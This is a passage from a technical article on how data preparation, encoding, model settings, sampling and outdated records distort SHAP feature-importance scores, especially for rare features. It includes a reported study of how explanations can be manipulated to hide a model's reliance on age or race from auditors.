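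In another set of experiments, the researchers trained the model on exact ages and changed only the data given to SHAP. For one person in the income data, age ranked first, with a SHAP value of 0.99. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 equal-width bands and replaced each age with the median for its band, the SHAP value for age fell to 0.37 and age ranked fifth.

A company could exploit this to hide its reliance on a sensitive feature. The researchers imagined an auditor who receives the finished model and prepared data, but cannot see or change how the company prepared the data. Acting as the company, they ran 300 rounds of an automated search for band boundaries that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible. The search had to keep the explanations at least as faithful as equal-width bands would. An explanation counted as faithful if its SHAP values still added up to the model's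 original decision.

The chosen boundaries mostly hid age better than equal bands did. But with two bands, only 88.6% of the explanations for the income data were faithful, so about one in nine contradicted the original decision. An auditor who could compare the explanations with the decisions people received might notice the contradictions. With seven bands, 94.6% were faithful, but the search then had less advantage over using no bands.

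Race was easier to hide. Merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero on the insurance data, and 98% of the explanations remained faithful. The researchers suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model and that the merger diluted it. Merging would have this effect if the model's contributions for the two groups had opposite signs and cancelled out.

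*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, November 2026) reached a conclusion that looks milder. Patel used the Adult income data to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows. The forest had 200 trees and was trained on exact ages, and Patel did not retrain it. Before each explanation, a small program replaced every age with the midpoint of its band. Patel tried 3, 5 and 10 bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, and explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people each time.

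Patel used KernelSHAP, whose random sampling makes its results vary slightly from run to run, and measured this noise by repeating the calculation on unchanged data. In all six versions, banding changed the SHAP value of age by more than the noise, with median changes 2.4 to 59 times as large. The largest ratio came from three bands of equal width, where the median change was about two percentage points of predicted probability. That ratio is high partly because the noise was so small, and it would have been different with another number of samples.

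The feature rankings barely changed. Patel compared them using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, and the median for each version was at least 0.979. The top three features typically stayed the same, and at most 5.8% of people changed predicted class. But between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, had an unusually large change in the SHAP value of age although their predicted class stayed the same.

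### What a frozen model can show

Freezing the model keeps its parameters the same, but the data it receives still change. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, adding a rounding step in front of the model is equivalent to leaving the model alone and rounding the ages of both the person being explained and the background data. A numerical check on 12 people found no difference between the two. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model trained on exact ages receives rounded ones. It can't separate SHAP's response to the new format from the model's response to different ages.

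It also does not show what happens when a dataset has only ever contained age bands. A model trained on such data would learn a different function, as in the derivation for the median cut. Patel came closest to testing this by training a second forest on banded ages. The median change in age's share of the credit was about twice as large as with the frozen model and five bands. Because both the model and the data had changed, Patel reports this only as a contrast.

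The two papers conflict less than they appear to. The shift of 20 places is an extreme among thousands of people, whereas 0.979 is a median over 120. The rankings also differ in length. The income data in the Virginia study have only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking separately counts the columns that encode a feature such as occupation. Patel kept each feature as one column, so that ranking has only 12 places.

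A rank correlation over 12 features is also a poor measure of how far any one of them moved. If one feature moves two places and the rest keep their order, the correlation is 0.979. If it falls from first to fifth, the correlation is still 0.93. Patel found that grouping age into three bands of equal width moved it by at least one place for 80% of people, which is compatible with a nearly unchanged overall ranking.

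In the normal example, a median cut leaves mean absolute SHAP unchanged at 0.80 but changes the SHAP value in an average row by 0.48. A row with *X* = 2 drops from 2 to 0.80, and a row with *X* = 0.1 rises from 0.1 to 0.80. The cut can therefore change one person's explanation substantially without changing the bar chart of mean absolute SHAP.

### When one quantity becomes many columns

The number of levels can also affect a feature's bar because of how software stores categories. Many models accept only numbers, so analysts often use one-hot encoding, which gives each level its own yes/no column. A person's occupation becomes a 1 in one column and a 0 in all the others. Patel notes that occupation in the Adult data would receive 15 separate SHAP values.

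Suppose an analyst divides the standard normal *X* into ten equal-sized groups. As a single feature with ten levels, *X* would still score 0.80, because no group straddles the average. If the analyst instead one-hot encodes the groups, with each group's average as its column's coefficient, *X* produces ten bars, ranging from 0.02 to 0.32 for the top and bottom groups. A reader who doesn't regroup the columns could easily rank *X* below a feature with a single bar of 0.40.

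Adding up the bars gives 1.44, which is too high because the bars leave out the signs of the SHAP values. In an additive model, the analyst can recover 0.80 by adding the ten columns' SHAP values within each row before taking absolute values and averaging. The separate bars also depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. If the analyst drops the bottom group's column and measures the other groups against that group, as many programs do, the top group's bar doubles to 0.63 while every prediction stays the same.

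When features interact, even adding SHAP values within rows can give the wrong total. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proved that re-expressing a quantity without loss, such as converting metres to feet, leaves its SHAP value unchanged if the model makes the same predictions. One-hot encoding also loses no information, but it changes the number of features among which SHAP divides the credit, so the sum over the columns generally differs from the original feature's SHAP value. In a simulated example with strong interactions, the sum often had the wrong sign. They propose treating the columns as one player that joins or leaves as a block. The paper covers observational SHAP, but one-hot encoding changes the number of players in interventional SHAP too.

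This can also affect a yes/no feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* gives the example of a smoker column that software turns into two, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". If a model divided the 15-point effect of solar panels equally between two such columns, each would score 0.15 instead of 0.30.

### Noise features with many values

One-hot encoding shortens the bars of a feature with many levels, but decision trees can lengthen them, even when the feature is pure noise. Each split in a tree uses the cut that best separates the outcomes in its training rows. A yes/no column has only one possible cut, while a column with a different number in every row has hundreds. One of those may look useful by chance. The tree then splits on the noise column, and SHAP assigns it importance.

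Researchers had long known that impurity importance, the older score based on the gain at a tree's splits, favors features with many values. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, showed that SHAP scores share this bias. The simulations had 120 rows and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature affected the outcome, SHAP still gave higher scores to those with many values. In a second version, only the two-category feature mattered, raising the probability of a positive outcome from 35% to 65%. Impurity importance ranked it last on average. SHAP did better but still inflated the scores of the noise features.

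Loecher also trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and included passenger ID as a feature. SHAP gave the ID a sizeable score, and shuffling the IDs hardly changed the score. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value, ahead of ticket class.

A larger test contained 50 features, with 2 to 51 possible values each. Five of the ten features with the fewest values influenced the outcome, and the other 45 were noise. Loecher measured how often a randomly chosen real feature scored higher than a randomly chosen noise feature. Guessing would give 0.50, while SHAP averaged 0.66 and impurity importance averaged 0.10. A real feature with few values can therefore rank low because noise features score higher, even if its own score has not fallen.

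In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, Loecher (2023) proposed a correction that compares the SHAP values from a forest trained on the rows in question with those from a forest trained on other rows. The two sets should agree for a real feature. For a noise feature, each forest fits different chance patterns, so the correction shrinks the feature's values towards zero. In the 50-feature test, the correction raised the figure from 0.66 to 0.89.

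Loecher adds that the inflated score is a bias only when the goal is to learn about the world. It correctly describes the forest, since the trees do use the noise column. The bias also isn't always strong enough to hide a real feature. In a related simulation in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), only impurity importance failed to identify a real feature with few values.

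In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (October 2026), Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues tried a correction that needs no second forest. Their method calculates the range each SHAP value could take if the training data contained a few more cases with unknown outcomes, and uses the smallest absolute value in that range as a pessimistic score. A tree's prediction at an end point, or leaf, is the share of positive cases among the training rows there. One extra case can move a leaf with 20 positives out of 60 only to between 20/61 and 21/61, but it can move a leaf with one positive out of two to between 1/3 and 2/3. Noise features with many values tend to create such small leaves.

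Zhu and colleagues repeated Loecher's five-feature simulation with a range of signal strengths. The pessimistic score reduced the importance of the noise features with many values. In the 50-feature test, with 2,000 rows and five repetitions, the results were much closer together than Loecher's:

| Score | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Pessimistic SHAP | – | 0.83 |
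| Loecher's shrunken SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| SHAP on rows left out of each tree's training | 0.73 | 0.85 |

A gain from 0.82 to 0.83 over five repetitions is too small to show that the pessimistic score ranks features better. The shrunken score was the best in Loecher's comparison but the worst in the newer one, so its advantage seems to depend on the details of the forest. Loecher let the trees grow until a leaf could hold a single row, so they could fit the most noise, which may explain why ordinary SHAP did so poorly there. Only the score calculated on left-out rows beat ordinary SHAP in both studies, and a random forest provides those rows without further training.

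## Where a real but rare feature is treated as noise

The definition of a SHAP value doesn't filter out noise, so a column that changes only one prediction in a thousand still gets credit for its share of that prediction. A real but rare feature can still look like noise if training kept it out of the model or shrank its effect, if the software calculated SHAP values from too few rows, or if a reader ignored everything below the longest bars. Each cause leaves different evidence, so an analyst can often tell them apart.

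### Too few cases for a split

Most programs that build decision trees don't make splits that leave very few training rows on one side, because an average over a handful of rows is unreliable. LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, requires at least 20 rows in each leaf by default. An older copy of LightGBM's parameter list gives this number, as does the documentation of parsnip, an R package that can run LightGBM. If 1% of 1,000 training homes have solar panels, any split on the panel column leaves at most ten homes on one side, so no tree can use the column, however many points panels add.

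By default, LightGBM discards a feature before training if no permitted split could use it, according to its *Parameters Tuning* guide. In the guide's example, a feature has one value in 995 rows and another in the remaining five, and each leaf must contain at least ten rows. LightGBM drops the feature, so its SHAP value would be zero in every row, including those five.

At 1% prevalence, a training set needs at least 2,000 rows to contain 20 cases. Even then, if a tree first splits the homes by floor area, ten homes with panels may land on each side, too few for either branch to separate them. For large datasets, the guide suggests a minimum leaf size of hundreds or thousands of rows. A minimum of 500 would require at least 50,000 training rows at this prevalence.

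The limit in XGBoost is a minimum child weight, which is 1 by default. XGBoost adds up a weight for each row in a proposed leaf. The weight is the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's error curves at the current prediction. With squared error, the usual choice for a numerical outcome such as a home rating, every row weighs 1, so a single home is enough. With the usual loss for a yes/no outcome, a row with predicted probability *q* weighs *q*(1 − *q*):

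| Current prediction | Weight of one row | Rows needed for a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 102 |

Suppose a model currently predicts a 10% risk of death for each of ten patients with a rare condition. Their combined weight is 0.9, below XGBoost's default minimum of 1, so XGBoost can't give them a leaf of their own, even if all ten died. The weights depend only on the current predictions, so a strong effect that the model hasn't yet learned doesn't increase them. LightGBM has a similar limit, but its default in the older parameter list is only 0.001, so it seldom matters.

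Once a rare feature clears these limits, it may rank higher in training than in the bar chart. Splitting on a yes/no feature reduces the total squared error by *np*(1 − *p*)β², where *n* is the number of training rows. In 10,000 homes, the reduction is about 22,300 for solar panels (15 points, 1% of homes) and 10,000 for loft insulation (2 points, 50% of homes). A tree would therefore split on panels first, although loft insulation has the longer bar.

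When a minimum leaf size keeps a model from using a real feature, the feature's SHAP value is exactly zero in every row, and the model's average error is large in the rows that have the feature. A model that can't use the panel column will rate homes with panels about 15 points too low on average, unless other columns help identify them. If the feature had no effect, that average error would be close to zero. Retraining with a smaller minimum leaf size should let the model pick up a real effect.

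Some analysts remove rare features before training. Zhang (2026), in *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, studied 421 older adults in Nanjing and first discarded predictors with almost no variance. The variance of a yes/no column is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% prevalence and 0.0099 at 1%, so this filter is more likely to remove rare features. It is a reasonable precaution in a study this small, where 1% of the sample is about four people. But a feature removed this way doesn't appear in the SHAP plot, and a reader can find out that it was removed only by comparing the original columns with the model's inputs.

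### Penalties that shrink rare effects

Linear models have no leaves, but they often include a penalty on large coefficients, and this penalty can weaken rare features more than common ones. Ridge regression shows how. With one feature, centred so that its mean is zero, it chooses the coefficient *b* that minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i-bx_i)^2+\lambda b^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\lambda}.$$

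Here $y_i$ is the outcome in row *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a centred yes/no feature, the sum of $x_i^2$ is *np*(1 − *p*). If its true effect is β, the sum of $x_iy_i$ is β*np*(1 − *p*) on average, so the average estimate is

$$b=\beta\,\frac{np(1-p)}{np(1-p)+\lambda}.$$

The penalty λ is the same for every feature, but *np*(1 − *p*) is much smaller for a rare feature, so the penalty shrinks its estimated effect more. The table gives the results for a 15-point effect with 10,000 rows and λ = 100.

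| Prevalence | Share of the effect kept | Estimated effect | Mean absolute SHAP | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 14.4 | 7.21 | 7.50 |
| 10% | 90% | 13.5 | 2.43 | 2.70 |
| 1% | 50% | 7.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1.4 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

Averaging over all homes had already reduced the score of solar panels to 0.30, and the penalty halves it again.

*The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows that standardising the column first fixes this problem in ridge regression. Dividing the column by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, makes the sum of squares equal to *n* for every feature. Each effect then keeps *n*/(*n* + λ) of its size, which is 99% here, regardless of prevalence. Standardising also makes the estimate noisier. If outcomes scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation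 of 10 points, the standard error for panels rises from 0.5 to 1.0 points. The reduced shrinkage is worth the extra noise when the true effect is 15 points, but for a column with no real effect, standardising only doubles the noise in the estimate.

The lasso penalises the absolute size of coefficients instead of their squares and sets small ones to exactly zero. Larsson and Wallin's formulas for uncorrelated features imply that, without random noise, scaling determines which features the lasso drops first as the penalty grows. If yes/no columns stay as zeros and ones, it drops those with the smallest β*p*(1 − *p*) first. Ranking by mean absolute SHAP gives the same order, so the lasso drops solar panels before loft insulation. After standardisation, the order follows the root mean square of the SHAP values, and it drops loft insulation first. The order depends on β alone only if each column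 is divided by its variance.

The choice of scaling matters in real data too. For a dataset on triazines, a family of chemical compounds, Larsson and Wallin list the five features with the largest lasso coefficients after standardisation. The same five features had coefficients of zero when they instead divided each column by its largest absolute value, which leaves a yes/no column unchanged.

Penalties in boosted trees have a milder effect. *Appendix to Gradient Boosting and XGBoost*, a 2018 derivation, shows that XGBoost adds λ to a leaf's total weight when it calculates the leaf's value. With squared error and λ = 1, a leaf with ten rows gets 10/11 of the correction it would get without the penalty, while a leaf with 1,000 rows gets almost all of it. Later trees can supply the rest, because each new tree fits the remaining errors.

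A shrunken effect produces SHAP values that are too small but not zero. The ridge model above still rates homes with panels about 7.5 points too low on average. Refitting it with a weaker penalty or a standardised column reduces that error.

### Effects too rare to detect

Changing the settings can't add information that the data lack. For a yes/no feature that is uncorrelated with the others, the ratio of its effect to the standard error of the estimate is

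$$\frac{\beta\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes around their expected values. This signal-to-noise ratio follows from the mean and variance that Larsson and Wallin derive. Rescaling the column doesn't change it, and nor does the ridge penalty, which shrinks the estimate and its standard error by the same factor.

In a dataset of 1,000 homes with σ = 10 points, if 1% have panels, the standard error of their effect is about 3.2 points. An effect of 15 points is 4.7 standard errors from zero and is easy to detect. An effect of 5 points is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a conventional significance test would detect it only about one time in three. If half the homes had panels, the same 5-point effect would be almost eight standard errors from zero. An 80% chance of detecting the 5-point effect would require about 3,200 homes at 1% prevalence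 and about 31,000 at 0.1%.

Lowering the minimum leaf size may recover the effect of the solar panels, but it also weakens a crude defence against fitting chance patterns in other rare columns. An analyst can tell a detection problem from shrinkage caused by a penalty by retraining the model on resampled data. A detection problem makes the estimate change greatly, perhaps even in direction, whereas a penalty shrinks it by a similar amount each time.

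### Rows that SHAP never sees

SHAP is slow for many models, so analysts often calculate it on a sample. This can make the score for panels misleading even if the model has learned the full 15-point effect. If 1% of homes have panels, the chance that a random sample of 100 homes includes none with panels is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%.

The background data are usually a sample as well. Write $p_e$ for the share of explained rows with the feature and $p_b$ for the share of background rows with it. In an additive model, the SHAP value is β(1 − $p_b$) where the feature is present and −β$p_b$ where it is absent, so

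$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}=\beta\,\bigl[p_e(1-p_b)+(1-p_e)p_b\bigr].$$

For a 15-point effect, small samples can give very different scores:

| Explained rows with panels | Background rows with panels | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 100 | None | 0.15 |
| 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 | 0.52 |
| None | None | 0 |

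With two independent samples of 100 rows each, the chance that both miss the feature is about 13%. When that happens, panels get a SHAP importance score of exactly zero, even if the model adds 15 points for them. Sampling can also exaggerate the score.

Samples of these sizes are common. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, a 2026 paper on checking language models' claims, used 100 random background rows and explained at most 500 rows per model. Explaining more rows would not add missing cases to the background. Patel used 40 background rows, and a sample of that size would miss a feature with 1% prevalence about two times in three. The R package kernelshap uses 200 by default, which lowers the chance of missing it to 13%.

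SHAP's documentation says that the whole training set can serve as the background for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference value or a k-means summary, which replaces the data with a few cluster averages. In an example report by Contextual AI on *Titanic* data, the software recommended such a summary when the background had only 891 rows. If the summary rounds each average to 0 or 1, a feature present in less than half of every cluster disappears from the background. A single row of zeros also removes the feature from the background. This halves the solar panels' score but leaves loft insulation at 1.00, so the rare feature falls further behind.

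Both problems are visible in the SHAP values. If the background contains no homes with panels, homes without panels get a value of exactly zero for that feature, while homes with panels get nonzero values. Analysts can avoid this by including some homes with panels in the background and weighting them appropriately. If none of the explained homes has panels, an additive model gives them all the same small value. Analysts can avoid this by explaining every home with panels and a random sample of the others, then weighting the two groups by their true shares.

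### KernelSHAP's exact zeros

KernelSHAP can also remove small values by design. Before it estimates the SHAP values for a row, an optional lasso step selects the features that seem to matter for that row, and the others get a SHAP value of exactly zero. This reduces noise when a model has many features and the software can sample only some of the possible feature sets.

According to its current documentation, SHAP has kept ten features by default since version 0.47.0. The earlier default used AIC, a statistical criterion that balances fit against the number of features, but only when the software had sampled less than 20% of the possible sets. Patel describes AIC selection as the default, which fits the older versions. The Contextual AI report includes a warning that the change would come in version 0.29, so the SHAP version given in a paper is a safer guide to which default it used than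 an old warning.

This selection step can keep a rare feature's large SHAP values but set its small ones to zero. In a home with panels, the panel feature has a SHAP value of 14.85, which probably puts it among the top ten features. In a home without panels, its value is −0.15, and ten other features may easily have larger absolute values. If selection sets the value to zero in all homes without panels, the mean absolute SHAP value falls from 0.30 to 0.15. A feature with a modest effect could have its values set to zero in every row.

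If no row has more than ten non-zero SHAP values in a model with many more features, the feature selection step is the likely cause. Patel switched it off by setting `l1_reg` to zero, because exact zeros would have created ties in the rankings. Recalculating the values with this setting shows whether a zero came from the model or from the selection step.

### Cut-offs in published studies

A rare feature may have a correct SHAP score that is small but not zero, and readers often discard the feature because it falls below a threshold or outside the top ten. Zhang limited the SHAP charts to the ten features with the highest mean absolute values, calculated on 126 people, to make the display more stable. A sample of that size has a 28% chance of including no one who has a feature with 1% prevalence.

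A cutoff on SHAP importance partly filters features by how common they are. If an analyst drops every feature that scores below 0.5 points, a feature with a 15-point effect is kept only if at least 1.7% of homes have it, while one with a 2-point effect is kept if about 15% do.

Some studies go further and treat a zero Shapley value as evidence that a feature doesn't matter in reality. Esguerra and Weinandy (2024), in *Factors predicting access to medications for opioid use disorder*, trained an XGBoost model on US treatment records to predict which patients would receive medication. They interpret a zero Shapley value to mean that a variable adds only noise and has no association with treatment. Neither conclusion follows, because a column the model doesn't use adds nothing to the prediction, not even noise, and a leaf limit may be the reason the model doesn't use it. *Null importance* (2026)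 also warns that a zero Shapley value does not imply zero contribution.

Esguerra and Weinandy's own results show why low scores need careful interpretation. Living arrangement ranked only 20th of 57 features, with 1.5% of total importance, even though 44.9% of admissions of people living independently led to medication, compared with 28.6% for people experiencing homelessness. SHAP probably attributed some of this difference to other columns, such as the type of facility. They examined living arrangement closely despite its rank, but a reader who kept only the top ten features would have missed it. They also acknowledge that earlier research links several low-ranking factors, including race and gender, to access to treatment.

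If a cut-off removed the feature from the chart, the feature still has a non-zero score in the full results. Its SHAP values may be among the largest in the model in the rows where it is present.

### Confidence intervals for the score

A cut-off would be easier to defend if it accounted for uncertainty. Zhang reported bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the score. But resampling the explained rows can't add a case that the sample never contained. If none of 100 explained homes has panels, every SHAP value is −0.15, so every resample gives a score of 0.15 and the interval has zero width.

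An interval based only on the explained rows also treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty of the model itself (*How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, 2026). *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) includes this uncertainty by training the model several times and calculating an interval from the variation among the scores.

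*RoSHAP* (2026) describes a test with ten real features in which a single SHAP run placed only four of them in the top 12. Several real features, including the strongest, had zero or near-zero scores. Combining SHAP results from repeated fits on resampled data identified the real features more consistently. However, repeated fits do not help if a leaf limit excludes the same rare column from every one.

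Whitehouse and colleagues offer the most direct method for mean absolute SHAP. Their interval is for the score calculated from the true average outcome for each combination of features, rather than from one fitted model. Averaging a fitted model's SHAP values would carry the model's errors into the score, so they add two corrections. One compares each estimated SHAP value with a calculation that pairs the explained row with a background row. The other uses the differences between actual and predicted outcomes.

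In the ridge example, the penalty reduced the panels' score from 0.30 to 0.15 and made the model underpredict the ratings of homes with panels by about 7.5 points. The second correction, if accurate, would use those errors to bring the score back to 0.30.

The absolute value creates another difficulty, because its graph has a sharp corner at zero and the usual theory needs a smooth curve. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |φ| with

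$$|\phi|\tanh(k|\phi|),$$

which is smooth at zero and almost equal to |φ| elsewhere. The number *k* controls how closely it follows the corner and must grow with the sample, but not too quickly. With *k* = 10, a SHAP value of 14.85 is practically unchanged, while one of −0.15 contributes 0.136 instead of 0.15. Since 99% of homes have the smaller value, the score for panels falls by about 5%. Rare features may therefore need larger samples before the approximation works well.

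If a feature is irrelevant, the estimated variance shrinks towards zero and the usual interval becomes unreliable. Whitehouse and colleagues solve this by setting a minimum variance, which can make the interval wider than necessary. They leave a general test of relevance for future work. Their experiments measure how accurately the method learns SHAP values for one continuous feature, not how often the intervals contain the true score, so the method's performance on rare yes/no features remains unknown.

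*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) did test coverage, but for a different score, one based on observational SHAP and squared error. With 500 rows and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of trials. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. The theory assumes continuous features, so it doesn't apply to a yes/no column for solar panels.

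Significance tests can have the same bias against rare features as the bar chart. *AICO* (2025) tests whether hiding a feature worsens the prediction in most test rows. Panels would be hard to detect this way because hiding them barely changes the prediction for 99 homes in 100. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) calculates standard errors and p-values only for features that SHAP has already selected, so a rare feature that SHAP did not select is never tested. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) also tests selected features, which can help expose false discoveries but does not recover features that the selection missed.

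Even a valid interval for the score should be reported with the feature's prevalence, because an interval close to zero can still allow a large effect if the feature is rare. For a yes/no feature in an additive model, the largest effect compatible with the interval is its upper end divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prevalence. For an interval from 0 to 0.30 points, that is 0.6 points if half of homes have the feature, but about 15 points if 1% do.

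## Out-of-date records, and when delay lowers the score

An analyst who prints a feature's prevalence beside its SHAP bar takes the figure from the table, so it can be wrong if the table is out of date. Delay can also distort the effect that the model learns, depending on the age of both the feature and the outcome.

### Record age and recording rate

Record age is the time between when a value was recorded and the time the prediction is for. Suppose an electricity supplier predicts how much power each home will use this winter, and takes the type of heating from a survey done five years ago. The record age is five years, and homes that have since installed a heat pump are still recorded as not having one. The recording rate, *s*, is the share of true cases that the record shows as cases. If 6% of homes now have a heat pump and the survey lists half of those, *s* is 50%.

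For a feature that is spreading, the recording rate *s* falls as records age. If the number of heat pumps doubles every five years and nobody removes one, *s* is 50% for five-year-old records and 25% for ten-year-old ones. A table with equal numbers of new and ten-year-old records has an overall recording rate of 62.5%.

Medical records often carry several dates for one value. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that developers distinguish when staff collected a sample, when the laboratory produced the result and when clinicians could see it. A value's age is counted from collection, because the result describes the patient at that moment. If a model predicts an event in advance, the lead time adds to that age. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, trained one model to predict sepsis, a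 life-threatening response to infection, 12 hours before it began. The model used measurements from the 12 hours before that, so they were 12 to 24 hours old when sepsis began.

A dataset can pair an old feature with a current outcome, such as this winter's electricity use, or with an outcome of the same age, such as electricity use in the winter of the survey. Energy certificates are an example of the second case because an assessor records a home's features and its rating together. If the feature and the outcome are equally old, the record age relative to the outcome is zero, and the column may be perfectly accurate. Its score misleads only readers who take it as a description of homes today.

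### An old feature with a current outcome

Suppose a heat pump adds β to a home's electricity use and a share *p* of homes have one. The survey lists a share *s* of these heat pumps and never lists one that isn't there. Suppose also that the unlisted heat pumps are similar to the listed ones, and that having a heat pump is unrelated to the other features.

Every home listed with a heat pump has one. The homes listed without one make up a share 1 − *ps* of the total, and they include a share *p*(1 − *s*) of the total that do have one, which raises the group's average use. The model learns the difference between the two groups:

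$$\beta-\beta\,\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}=\beta\,\frac{1-p}{1-ps}.$$

The recorded prevalence is *ps*, so the formula for yes/no features gives

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}=2\cdot\beta\,\frac{1-p}{1-ps}\cdot ps(1-ps)=s\cdot 2\beta p(1-p).$$

The score is exactly *s* times its value under perfect records, no matter how common the feature is. With *p* = 6%, *s* = 50% and β = 10 kilowatt-hours a day, the score falls from 1.13 to 0.56.

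The learned effect barely changes in this example, from 10 to 9.7, because only about 3% of the homes listed without a heat pump actually have one. Almost all of the drop in the score comes from the recorded prevalence, which is 3% instead of 6%. If half of all homes had a heat pump, a third of the homes listed without one would actually have one, and the learned effect would fall to 6.7. So for a rare feature, an analyst who prints the effect and the prevalence beside the bar gets the effect nearly right.

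Diagnoses often enter health records late in this way. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) points out that a diabetes code is dated to the diagnosis, not to when the patient developed the disease. Until the diagnosis, the patient counts as someone without diabetes.

### When the outcome is just as old

If the supplier trains the model on electricity use in the winter of the survey, no heat pump is missing from the data. A share *ps* of homes had one at the time, and each added β to the home's electricity use. The model learns the full effect, so the score is 2β*ps*(1 − *ps*), or 0.58 in the example.

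The age of the outcome therefore has little effect on the score of a rare feature but a large effect on that of a common one, as the following figures for *s* = 50% and β = 10 show.

| Prevalence today | Learned effect, current outcome | Score with perfect records | Score, current outcome | Score, equally old outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9.7 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
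| 90% | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 4.95 |

In the last row, old data raise the score. If 90% of homes have a heat pump today and 45% had one at the time of the survey, ownership varied much more between homes then. When the outcome data are equally old, the score rises if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *s*), which is two-thirds for *s* = 50%.

### Errors in both directions

Records can also list features that are no longer there, such as a heat pump that the owner has removed. Let *f* be the share of homes without a heat pump that the record lists as having one. The recorded prevalence is then

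$$q=ps+(1-p)f.$$

*Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* applies this formula to diagnostic codes. In its example, 10% of people have a condition, and the record correctly flags 70% of them but incorrectly flags 10% of everyone else. The recorded prevalence is therefore 16%, higher than the true 10%, even though the record misses 30% of the real cases.

With a current outcome, the learned effect and the score become

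$$\beta\,\frac{p(1-p)(s-f)}{q(1-q)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(s-f)\cdot2\beta p(1-p).$$

The score is now multiplied by *s* − *f*. If the survey still lists half of the heat pumps but also wrongly lists one in 3% of the homes without one, the score falls only a little further, from 0.56 to 0.53. The learned effect drops from 9.7 to 4.8, about half the true effect, because almost half of the listed heat pumps don't exist. The recorded prevalence, 5.8%, is close to the true one. When records only miss cases, the learned effect is instead close to the true one and the recorded prevalence is too low.

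*Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* reports the same pattern for estimates of vaccine effectiveness. Unrecorded vaccinations distort the estimate most when most people are vaccinated, and false records of vaccination distort it most when few are. For a rare feature, a few false entries can therefore distort the learned effect far more than many missing ones.

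If the outcome dates from the same time as the record and the entries were correct then, the model still learns the feature's full effect, and the score depends only on how common the feature was.

### Quantities that drift

A measured quantity, such as blood pressure, can rise in some people and fall in others while its overall distribution stays the same. Suppose it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ both when it was recorded and now, and its old and current values have correlation *r*. Suppose also that the current outcome changes by β for each unit of the current value.

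Someone whose old value was two standard deviations above the mean is now, on average, only 2*r* standard deviations above it. A model that has only the old values therefore learns a slope of *r*β. Since the old values are as spread out as the current ones,

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}=r\cdot\beta\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi},$$

which is *r* times the score for current values. If βσ is 1 and *r* is 0.5, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The model's accuracy suffers more, because the old values explain only *r*², or 25%, of the variance that the current ones would explain. With an equally old outcome, the score stays at 0.80.

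The result for yes/no features has the same form. If removals and new installations balance, the recorded prevalence equals the true one, and *s* − *f* is the correlation between the recorded and true values.

Epidemiologists call a version of this problem regression dilution. Clarke, Shipley and colleagues describe it in *Underestimation of risk associations due to regression dilution* (1999), for studies that measure people once and then follow them for years. Disease is generally less strongly associated with that single measurement than with a person's usual level. Their regression dilution ratio is the slope of the observed association divided by the slope of the real one.

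In the simplest version, the recorded value is the true value plus random error. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the resulting slope as ρβ, where

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the error. SHAP scores shrink less than the slope does. The error also spreads out the recorded values, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, so for normally distributed values and errors the score falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{\rho}$.

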